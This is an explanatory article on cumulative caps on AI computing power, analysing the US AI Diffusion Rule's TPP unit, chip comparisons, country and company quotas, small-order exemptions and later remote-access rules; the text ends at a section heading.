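# Cumulative compute caps: how to set a limit on accumulated AI computing power, and how the limit ages

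## What a cumulative compute cap is and what it is for

A cumulative compute cap is a limit on the total AI processing power that a country, a company or a single site may accumulate. The count carries over from year to year, so a holder that has reached the cap can add nothing more until the authority that set it raises it, or until some of the holder's old chips stop counting toward it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, wrote the best-known example in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have given most countries a fixed allowance of advanced AI chips for the three years to the end of 2027. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, but the rule is probably still the most fully worked-out cap any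 government has written.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work of running an AI model. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a GPU that the American firm Nvidia released in 2022. One chip is of little use for building a large model, so developers use fast links to connect thousands of them in a data centre, forming a cluster that can work on a single job.

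Training requires the largest clusters. A model is a long series of mathematical operations containing adjustable numbers, called weights. BIS notes that before training, a model's outputs are largely meaningless. During training, the developer feeds data through the model, and an algorithm compares the output with what it should have been and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats, often for weeks or months, and the whole process is called a training run. Afterwards, the developer uses the finished weights to answer users' requests, which also takes processing power. The same chips can generally do either job, so a cap on a holder's chips restricts both.

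Two units measure compute, and their names are almost identical. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for instance one multiplication of two numbers, and a total in FLOP is an amount of work. FLOP/s means operations per second, which is a speed. They stand to each other as kilometres stand to kilometres per hour, and time connects them:

operations done = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds

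Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. If utilisation is 40 per cent, a round figure for illustration, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10^18 operations per second and need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to do 10^25 operations. A thousand H100s would need about nine and a half months.

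Governments have set thresholds both for total operations and for operations per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews one of each. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on large clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The exponents alone don't show which threshold is stricter. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the US threshold would perform the EU's 10^25 operations in just under three days.

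A cap on chips limits how much computing a holder can do in any one month, and so how large a model it can train in a reasonable time. A holder at its cap can still run the same machines year after year, so the total number of operations it has performed keeps growing.

### Why governments regulate compute

All of these limits rest on the observation that more compute has tended to produce better models. BIS attributed progress in AI "partly" to dramatic increases in computing power and training data. According to Ansari, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. (The frontier is the most capable models, or the largest clusters, in existence at a given time.) Compute explains only part of the progress because developers also find methods that get more out of the same number of operations. A regulator who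 counts compute is therefore measuring a proxy for capability.

Regulators use the proxy because the alternatives are worse. Ansari lists three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can withhold chips through export controls and licences. It is also quantifiable, so a legislator can set a numerical limit on it. Model weights, by contrast, can be sent anywhere in the world instantly once stolen, as BIS points out, and the original owner may still have every file. Chips have to be shipped physically, and a chip that has gone to one buyer is not available to another.

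Few firms can make the chips, either. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A handful of governments can therefore regulate nearly the whole supply. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking and that the tools for more exact control are late. He cites an estimate that on-chip meters, which would count operations directly, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. For now, a regulator who wants to limit a foreign holder's compute has little choice but to count hardware.

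### Four kinds of limit

A per-chip performance ceiling restricts chips by speed. BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which also accounts for the precision of the numbers a chip processes. Its strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and to some slower chips with high performance for their area. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830. The ceiling keeps particular products from particular buyers but doesn't limit quantity, so a buyer may acquire any number of chips that fall just below it.

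An annual quota limits quantity but resets to zero each year. The AI Diffusion Rule contained one for small orders. Any single buyer outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer that used the whole allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would lawfully have acquired about 5,100 H100s. BIS used the word "cumulative" for the running total within each year, so readers can't tell from that word alone whether a limit ever resets.

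The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the operations in one training run. It does not forbid anything, but a developer whose model passes it must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Because each model is measured separately, a company with an enormous stock of chips can stay below the threshold by training smaller models. The threshold also relies on compute figures that developers calculate and report themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

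A cumulative compute cap limits the total computing power its holder has accumulated. The AI Diffusion Rule capped a country at 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, which a White House fact sheet from January 2025 described as 50,000 advanced GPUs.

A simple example shows how a cumulative cap differs from an annual quota. Suppose a buyer purchases 20,000 H100-class chips every year, at a steady rate, and none of them wears out. One regulator sets an annual quota of 20,000 chips, and another sets a cumulative cap of 50,000.

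| End of year | Stock under an annual quota of 20,000 | Stock under a cumulative cap of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 50,000 (reached at mid-year) |
| 4 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

At 20,000 chips a year, this buyer never exceeds the quota but reaches the 50,000-chip cap midway through the third year. A buyer that starts at 20,000 chips and doubles its purchases each year reaches the cap three quarters of the way through the second year, after buying 30,000 of that year's 40,000 chips.

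The other two limits would have treated the steady buyer differently. A per-chip ceiling would have allowed all of the buyer's H100s or none of them, depending on whether the H100 exceeded it. The EU threshold could have applied within the first year, because 20,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks. But it would have applied only if the buyer used that much compute on a single model, and it would have imposed duties without stopping purchases.

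A cumulative count is the natural choice for someone worried about large training runs, because a developer trains on its whole stock of hardware, not just this year's deliveries. But unlike an annual quota, a bare cap of 50,000 lets the buyer take all 50,000 in the first month, when they make up a larger share of the world's hardware than they ever will again. BIS addressed this in one part of the AI Diffusion Rule, where the ceilings for approved companies rose each quarter.

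### Two aims that a cap can serve

A cap may be meant to keep the holder behind the frontier, in which case the right number depends on what the leading developers have. Or it may be meant to keep the holder from reaching a fixed dangerous capability, such as a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In that case the leaders' position doesn't matter, because the model is just as dangerous when someone else has a better one.

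BIS appealed to both. It justified regulating at all largely by dangers of the fixed kind, namely help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction and powerful offensive cyber operations. The White House fact sheet lists the same dangers. But BIS justified the allowances by reference to the frontier. Countries within their quota were to be free to develop "any AI models short of the frontier", and BIS set the ceilings for approved companies at clusters roughly 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. BIS also aimed, among other things, to limit the diversion of chips to embargoed countries and to encourage buyers to accept security conditions in return for a larger allowance.

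As time passes, one of the two aims requires raising the cap and the other requires lowering it. Suppose the world's largest cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents today (one H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100) and doubles every year. A cap of 50,000 leaves the holder with half as much as the leader. After three years, the leader has 800,000 and the holder has a sixteenth of that. To preserve the original ratio, a regulator would have to raise the cap to 400,000.

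Now suppose a dangerous model needs 200,000 H100s for a three-month training run, more than anyone has, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After two years, 50,000 H100s are enough, and the capped holder can train the model without exceeding its limit. By the third year, a regulator would need a cap below 25,000 to prevent this. The original cap is now too loose to prevent the dangerous model and much too tight for its other purpose. Real growth rates differ, but the two purposes will conflict in the same way as long as clusters grow and methods improve.

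BIS connected the two aims by arguing that staged diffusion would give time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop mitigations before the largest clusters spread around the world. In the invented case, the leader can train the dangerous model after about six months and the capped holder after 24, so the cap causes a delay of about a year and a half. That delay may be very valuable if somebody uses it to build defences. But keeping a holder a fixed distance behind the leader only postpones a capability, so it cannot achieve the goal of a regulator who wants the holder never to have it.

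Whoever sets a cap therefore has to decide which aim comes first, because most later choices depend on it. A regulator who wants to maintain a gap needs good information about other people's clusters and a way to raise the cap. A regulator who wants to block a capability needs the legal power to lower the cap after holders have reached it, and an estimate of the minimum compute the capability requires, which is much harder to get than information about clusters.

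### The US rules in order

- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave most countries a cumulative chip quota and gave exporters until 15 May to comply.
- May 2025: Two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025).
- January 2026: With BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US government moved exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
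- November 2026: BIS brought the Remote Access Rule into force, which requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to companies from China and other restricted countries, and which formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

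## Choosing the unit: turning different chips into one number

A cap on accumulated computing power needs a unit in which old and new chips can be added together. BIS used total processing performance (TPP). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* attributes the choice of computing power over a plain chip count to differences in size between individual chips. But BIS had devised TPP for its per-chip ceiling. The AI Diffusion Rule then added it up over a whole country, and some of the unit's faults become serious only when it is used that way.

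### How to calculate TPP

The legal definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and most of the arithmetic in an AI model takes this form. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speed on a datasheet therefore usually includes the doubling already, and doubling it again would give twice the right answer. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied, or in the longer one if their lengths differ.

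The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations:

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830

The results agree because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles how many the chip can process per second. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this out, which puts a chip built for 8-bit work on the same scale as one built for 16-bit work. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the agency's licensing threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

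Where a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS takes the highest. It uses dense speeds, which exclude any gain from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. This exclusion is easy to miss because Nvidia's headline speeds often include sparsity. The H100's headline speed at 16 bits is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as its dense 8-bit speed. Someone who multiplied the headline speed by 16 would get a TPP of about 31,660 and wrongly conclude that a country quota of 790 million TPP covered only 25,000 H100s.

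All of this depends on the manufacturer's claimed peak speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had to work out the peak itself for most general-purpose processors because their makers rarely publish it. It found that BIS had not even settled whether to use a processor's normal clock speed or its faster "boost" speed. According to CSET, a processor reaches its peak only if it is properly cooled, all the data is already inside it, it never waits for memory, and no operation depends on the result of another. Real workloads seldom meet all four conditions.

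### The published caps in H100s

Licence applicants calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile. Dividing the total by 15,830 converts it into H100-equivalents. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the think tank CSIS, uses this method to convert the country quota into 49,901 H100-equivalents. The table also includes the threshold of 12 million TPP that triggers a licence requirement under the Remote Access Rule, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

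| Amount in TPP | What it applies or applied to | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | Shipments that exporters had to report under the small-order exception (2025) | 202 |
| 12 million | Remote access for companies from restricted countries (2026) | 758 |
| 26.9 million | Small orders by one buyer in one year (2025) | 1,699 |
| 253 million | Large orders that exporters had to report in closely allied countries (2025) | about 16,000 |
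| 790 million | Country quota to the end of 2027 (2025) | about 49,900 |
| 5,064 million | Approved company's ceiling in one country in 2027 (2025) | about 319,900 |

The 2025 amounts seem to be based on round numbers of H100s. Dividing them by 15,825, the TPP of one H100, gives almost exactly 200, 1,700, 16,000, 50,000 and 320,000. BIS probably decided how many H100s to allow and then multiplied, which would make the H100 the rule's reference chip even though the country quota is written in TPP.

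The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the 2026 threshold equals about 750 "H100 or H200 chips". The two chips have the same TPP, but they aren't equally good at running AI models.

### Different chips under the same quota

This table uses the dense speeds that Nvidia and its competitor AMD publish. The last column divides 790 million by each chip's TPP.

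| Chip | TPP | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 312 | 2,039 | 158,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,830 | 989 | 3,350 | 49,900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 989 | 4,800 | 49,900 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 1,307 | 6,000 | 37,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 21,900 |
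| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 2,500 | 8,000 | 13,200 |

Chip names can be ambiguous. "H100" here means the fastest version; Nvidia also sells a plug-in card version with a TPP of only about 12,100. A GB300 board carries two GPUs and a general-purpose processor, but the table's GB300 row covers only one GPU. Harithas must also be counting single GPUs, because he converts the country quota into 13,192 GB300s, which implies a TPP of just under 60,000 each.

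### Low-precision arithmetic

The first five chips in the table have the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8, but the GB300's TPP is higher at 4 bits than at 16. It performs 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which would give a TPP of 40,000, and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives 60,000. BIS's definition uses the higher figure. Nvidia had good commercial reasons to favour 4-bit speed, since a finished model can often run at that precision with little loss of quality, but a developer training at 16 bits doesn't benefit from it.

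Compared with the B200, the GB300 has two thirds more TPP, a ninth more 16-bit speed and the same memory bandwidth. A country that used its whole quota on GB300s would have had the 16-bit speed of about 33,300 H100s, a third less than if it had bought H100s. The gap appears wider for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, whose preliminary figures imply a TPP of about 64,000 at 16 bits and at least 140,000 at 4 bits.

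The error can also run the other way. In TPP, a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. That is a reasonable description of the circuitry, but nobody has shown that it matches what the operation contributes to a model. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, already train largely at 8 bits. If they learn to train at 4 bits without making the model worse, a full quota of GB300s will perform four times as many useful operations per second as a full quota of H100s working at 16 bits. So the same cap of 790 million TPP can be too strict or too generous for a holder of new chips, depending on which training method they use, and the regulator doesn't control that.

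A small fix would be to use each chip's highest TPP at 8 bits or more and ignore shorter formats. The GB300 would then count as 40,000. The regulator would have to lower the 8-bit minimum once 4-bit training became common, so it would need to monitor how developers train as well as what they buy.

### Memory

A model's weights are stored in memory chips next to the processor, which has to fetch them before it can calculate. Memory bandwidth is how fast it can fetch them. A model writes text one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) at a time, and a conventional model uses all its weights for every token.

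A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times per second and give a single user at most 48 tokens per second. The H200 reads 4,800 GB per second, which raises the limit to 69 tokens per second. At 48 tokens per second, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, the H100 performs about 6.7 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of one per cent of its 8-bit peak. Nearly all the arithmetic speed that TPP measures is therefore idle.

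Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Arithmetic speed then matters more, and in training, where the chip processes large amounts of data at once, it usually matters a great deal. But the H200 keeps an advantage in serving users, because it also has 141 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, and can hold more conversations alongside the weights. A country could have filled its quota with H200s instead of H100s and gained 43 per cent more memory bandwidth without using any more TPP. A full quota of the oldest chip in the table, the A100, would have had almost twice the memory bandwidth of a full quota of H100s, but the country would have had to buy, house and power 158,000 A100s.

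BIS had noticed the problem by January 2025. When exporters notified BIS of shipments of certain less powerful chips to China, its reviewers were to check whether a chip exceeded 2,800 TPP and whether its memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 GB per second. A year later, BIS made bandwidth a formal criterion in its H200 rule. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review for China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200, falls just under both limits. Designers can't avoid the bandwidth limit by relabeling connections, because any connection to memory that an exporter leaves out of a chip's interconnect bandwidth counts toward its memory bandwidth.

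This blocks a chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, which a limit on TPP alone would let through. But it tests one chip at a time, so no one adds up the bandwidth that a buyer with permission for H200s accumulates. The H200 rule does limit quantity, by capping exports of each product to China at half of what US customers have received, measured in TPP. The unit hardly matters for that cap, because it compares quantities of the same chip and the ratio would be identical in TPP, chips or bandwidth.

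For a cumulative cap on mixed hardware, the equivalent fix would be to limit a second total. Suppose a regulator caps both TPP and memory bandwidth at the combined totals for 50,000 H100s, which for bandwidth is 167,500 TB per second. A holder buying only H200s would reach the bandwidth limit first, at about 34,900 chips, while one buying only GB300s would reach the TPP limit first, at about 13,200. This would require a second set of accounts, and probably a second argument about which number to pick.

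### Interconnect and software

During a training run, the chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, and if the links between them (the interconnect) are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Aggregate TPP doesn't measure interconnect speed, so it is the same for 50,000 H100s whether they are in one well-connected cluster or scattered across a hundred universities. The single cluster matters much more to a regulator worried about large training runs.

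BIS has tried to regulate interconnect speed, with poor results. Its original rule of October 2022 restricted only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at communicating with each other. According to CSET, Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the communication threshold. BIS concluded that these chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the interconnect criterion a year later. According to Harithas, DeepSeek trained its models on one of them, the H800. The episode suggests that chipmakers can easily design around a hard limit on interconnect, and that engineers can make up for part of the lost speed. It doesn't show that interconnect is unimportant. The H200 rule still requires exporters to declare interconnect bandwidth and have a laboratory confirm it, but it sets no ceiling.

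It may be better to deal with interconnect by choosing which chips to add together, much as the Remote Access Rule does. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. This leaves isolated machines out of the total and allows the unit to stay simple, whereas a country quota counts chips whether or not they are linked.

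Software is harder to put into a formula. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a large collection of programming tools that most AI developers already use. Developers who switch to another maker's chips may have to rewrite programs and retrain staff. Harithas gives the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B as 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. If those are dense 16-bit figures, its TPP is between 4,480 and 6,400, which on paper puts it level with the A100 or somewhat above. But of the 263 AI models for which the research group Epoch AI had hardware records, only two had used Ascend chips. Weak software is probably one cause and scarce supply must be another, but their effects can't be separated using these numbers. A country that filled a cap with chips like these would use up as much TPP as one that bought Nvidia's, but might get much less done.

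### Other units

One alternative is to count operations per second at a single precision. The US government did this in 2006, when it replaced an older measure of computers, composite theoretical performance, with one based on 64-bit speed. According to the Federal Register notice, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this removed the inflation that short numbers had caused under the old formula. The complaint about the GB300 today is very similar. At 16 bits, a GB300 would count as 2.5 H100s instead of 3.8.

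The drawback is that the chosen precision can go out of use. Scientific simulation needs 64-bit numbers, but AI does not, and Nvidia has cut back the circuits for them. The H100 peaks at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and the GB300 at under 2 trillion, so the newer chip would score far lower on the 2006 basis. A 16-bit unit could fail in the same way if designers kept increasing 8-bit and 4-bit speed but not 16-bit speed. TPP at least avoids this problem, because a designer cannot lower a chip's score by weakening one precision while strengthening another.

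A great advantage of counting chips is that a customs officer can do it. Politicians and journalists also think in chips, as the White House did in its fact sheet. But a count is a poor legal unit unless the law names the exact product. Fifty thousand GB300s have 12 times the TPP of 50,000 A100s, so a buyer limited by number would order the largest chip on sale. Manufacturers could help buyers get more computing power under the limit by packaging more silicon as one "chip". The B200 already has two pieces of silicon in one package, and someone has to decide whether that is one chip or two.

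A cap could also be set in electrical power, because a large data centre can't easily conceal its electricity supply and an inspector can read a meter without knowing what is in the racks. In November 2026, The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia would require data centres to disclose their power use as well as their GPU imports. But a cap on power favours whoever has the most efficient chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the GB300 at up to 1,400. With 50 megawatts for chips alone, a site could run 71,400 H100s or 35,700 GB300s, and the GB300s together would have about 90 per cent more TPP and a quarter more 16-bit speed. Cooling and ordinary servers also draw power, so the meter gives only an upper bound on AI computing. Power seems more useful for checking a declared number of chips than for setting the cap.

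The remaining option is to time the hardware on a standard training job or a standard set of user requests. This would capture the combined effect of memory, interconnect and software, and in principle it comes closest to measuring what a regulator cares about. The laboratory tests in the BIS rule on H200s are a small step towards this. Before export, an independent US laboratory has to examine a sample from each batch and confirm that the chips don't exceed the declared TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications, but it doesn't have to time them on a model.

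Timing chips would bring new difficulties. A chip that is better at training than at serving users would need two scores, and the regulator would have to decide how to combine them. A seller whose customer is close to the cap would want a slow result, and could get one by using badly tuned software. New software could also make the scores out of date. If it made a holder's existing chips 20 per cent faster, the regulator would have to choose between keeping the old scores and raising them, which could put the holder over its cap even though it had bought no new chips.

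## Choosing who holds the quota and for how long

Once every chip has a value in TPP, a regulator has to decide whose total it counts toward and over what period. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS kept four kinds of total: one for each country, one for each approved company within a country, one for an approved company's chips worldwide, and one for a single buyer's small orders in a calendar year. Chips counted in one total generally weren't counted in the others, and most of the rule's weaknesses come from the gaps between these totals.

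### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but eased the requirement for 18 allies, including the UK, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It judged that their governments already worked to prevent diversion (the resale or transfer of chips to buyers barred by the US) and that their firms would use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. A company with both its headquarters and its data centre in these countries could generally buy unlimited chips without a licence after certifying that it wouldn't pass them on. BIS kept its presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse applications, for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The remaining countries, roughly 150, formed a middle group, which was the only one with country quotas.

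BIS grouped buyers both by their location and by where their ultimate parent company had its headquarters. It used the second test because Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The two tests can conflict, for example when a Singaporean company wants chips for a data centre in Germany. One paragraph of the rule gives a presumption of approval, with no ceiling, to any application for chips going to Germany, while another puts any company with a Singaporean parent under the quota system. But BIS counted licences by destination, and Germany had no quota to count them against. An authority that uses both location and nationality has to decide which one prevails.

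### The country quota

BIS would normally approve licence applications until a middle-group country had used up its 790 million TPP (about 49,900 H100-equivalents), and would then apply a "policy of denial". Exporters had to attach a purchase order or a firm contract to each application, and a licence would normally lapse after a year.

The quota was a default that a government could have had raised by up to 100 per cent, to about 99,800 H100-equivalents, by assuring the US that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. When BIS published the rule, the list of such governments was empty. An exporter that wanted more than the quota allowed could name in its application the foreign officials the US should approach, so a commercial order could have started a diplomatic negotiation. A government usually owns few of the chips on its territory, but it runs the customs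 service and the courts, and the prospect of a larger quota gives it a reason to use them to protect the chips. This is probably the best argument for making a country the holder.

BIS let private firms import chips to build into servers, or to store before shipping them on, without using any of the country's quota, provided the firms kept records of what entered and left each facility. Without this exception, a country that assembles servers for export could have used up its quota on machines it would not use itself.

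### Routes for approved companies

A company that wanted more than a share of the country quota could apply to become a national validated end user. BIS would examine its ownership, its ties to foreign armed forces, and its physical and computer security. The company would also have to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese firms. It would receive its own ceiling in each country where BIS approved it.

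| Period | Ceiling per company and country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
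| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The figures are running totals, so a company that held 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter. By the second quarter of 2025, one approved company could hold more than the three-year quota of the country where it operated, and by 2027 it could hold 6.4 times that quota.

These chips did not count toward the country quota, and BIS set no limit on the number of approved companies. Ten of them in one country could have held 3.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027. The rule therefore capped only the computing power in a country that was outside BIS's approval system. BIS said it wanted the quotas to push companies into that system.

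Approved companies also needed BIS's permission to train a model outside the US and the 18 allies if its weights were unpublished and its training took more than 10^26 operations. The hardware ceiling alone would not have prevented such training by 2027, because 320,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^26 operations in about nine days.

Companies from the US and the 18 allies could also seek universal validated end user status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. The status limited where the whole corporate group could place the computing power it owned. A US company had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States. Any company with the status could place no more than 25 per cent outside the US and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. BIS reasoned that American developers might need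 large clusters abroad to keep their lead, but that the largest clusters should be located where the risk of diversion was low.

A US company with a million H100-equivalents could place up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-group countries. It could place at most 70,000 in each of these, so it would need at least four to use its full allowance. A smaller competitor with 100,000 could place only 7,000 in each. Because the limits were percentages of a company's total computing power, they favoured companies that were already large, and a company could raise its allowance in a country such as Malaysia by building more data centres in the US.

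Under the text, smaller American firms seem to have had a way around this. The 7 per cent share applied only to companies with universal status, and companies from the allied group were also eligible for national status. A US cloud company that applied for national status alone could apparently have used the ceilings in the table instead, though it would have needed a separate approval for each country.

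### The small-order exemption

Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, but this exemption was also closed to any buyer whose parent company was based in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS considered that amount well below what the most advanced models require and did not want to disrupt ordinary business. Harithas points out that these purchases did not count toward the country quota either.

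Small exempt orders can add up to a very large one:

10 buyers × 3 years × 26.9 million TPP = 807 million TPP

That is about 51,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the country quota, which the country would still have had in addition. Twenty buyers would have doubled the amount.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had anticipated that a company might use subsidiaries to multiply its allowance. Its regulation, *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips, so ten subsidiaries of one group would have shared a single allowance. Shipments from all sellers counted toward that allowance. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, which ruled out distributors, according to BIS's preamble. The exemption did not cover transfers within a country, so nine buyers could not use it to hand their chips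 to a tenth. Each buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and sellers had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s.

These conditions stop one company from posing as ten, but ten independent companies can still buy chips under the exemption because BIS set no ceiling on exempt purchases per country. The section also doesn't expressly prevent ten owners from putting their machines in the same building and renting them to the same customer. BIS might well have treated such an arrangement as a transfer that needed a licence, and the certificates and notices would have given it a chance to detect one. But the chips would not have counted against the country's quota. A simple fix would be to count exempt orders against the quota without requiring a licence for them, which would keep the total accurate and spare small buyers the paperwork.

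### First come, first served

No buyer had a reserved share of the country quota, so five orders of just under 10,000 H100s each in 2025 would have used it up. A university that wanted 5,000 chips in 2026 would then have needed to get approved status or wait until after 2027, although it could still have bought about 1,700 a year through the small-order exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips licensed to a company without validated status count against the host country's allowance. A foreign cloud firm serving foreign customers could therefore have used up that allowance. BIS decided each license application, so the host government had no formal role in dividing the allowance among buyers.

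Requiring a purchase order made it hard to reserve quota for a project that might never happen, and the one-year limit on licences pushed buyers to use what they had. Both measures reduce hoarding, but they favour companies with money and a building ready. BIS also promised to publish how much of each quota remained, which is fair to applicants, but I expect buyers to order sooner when they see a shared allowance running down.

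A regulator could instead reserve part of the quota for each year or for public research, or let the host government allocate it. Government allocation would put the decision closer to people who know the country's needs, but it would also let officials give valuable shares of the quota to their friends.

### Equal quotas for unequal countries

India and Malta were both in the middle group and had the same quota, although India has about 1.45 billion people and Malta just over half a million. The quota comes to one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 Maltese. Harithas objects to grouping India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen, when these countries differ enormously in their ambitions for AI and in how much the US government trusts them.

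BIS explained why it wanted the quotas, which it called "uniform", but not why they should be equal. Equal quotas can reasonably be defended if the danger is a cluster large enough to train a certain kind of model, because 50,000 chips can do the same work in Malta as in India, regardless of population. They also spare the regulator from ranking 150 governments in public.

That defence works only if each country's chips pose a separate danger. About 150 quotas of 49,900 H100-equivalents add up to roughly 7.5 million. Most small states would have used almost none of their quotas, while India might have run out early. An equal quota is therefore likely to constrain the few countries with real demand and leave large allowances unused elsewhere. A company that needs chips but has no special reason to be in India could move to one of those other countries.

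Allocating quotas by population would be a poor substitute because it would give Bangladesh far more than Israel, whatever their computing plans. Shares based on existing data-centre capacity would follow demand more closely but would reward countries that had started early. BIS's doubling of the quota for cooperative governments adjusted for trust but not for country size, so even a fully cooperative India would have received only twice the default.

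### Country, company or site

It makes sense for a country to hold the quota if the regulator mainly wants help from that country's government, and for a company to hold it if the regulator wants to impose conditions, because a company can be inspected and can lose its approval. But new companies can form, and existing ones can merge or rent computing power to each other, so a cap on each company doesn't limit the total across companies unless the regulator caps that too. BIS could have set a second, higher cap on the combined total for all approved companies in a country.

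A limit on each site matches the technical concern most closely, because a training run usually uses chips that work together. But it is difficult to decide what counts as one site.

None of the three identifies who is using the chips. Harithas cites projections by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Chinese company ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Under a country quota, licensed chips in those data centres would count as Malaysian. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew partly by renting computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips themselves. The Remote Access Rule addresses this by counting the computing power that such customers receive. For a regulator concerned about a particular user, this is a better target than the country where the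 chips are located, but it is much harder to observe because the customer can change overnight without any chips moving.

### The start, length and end of the window

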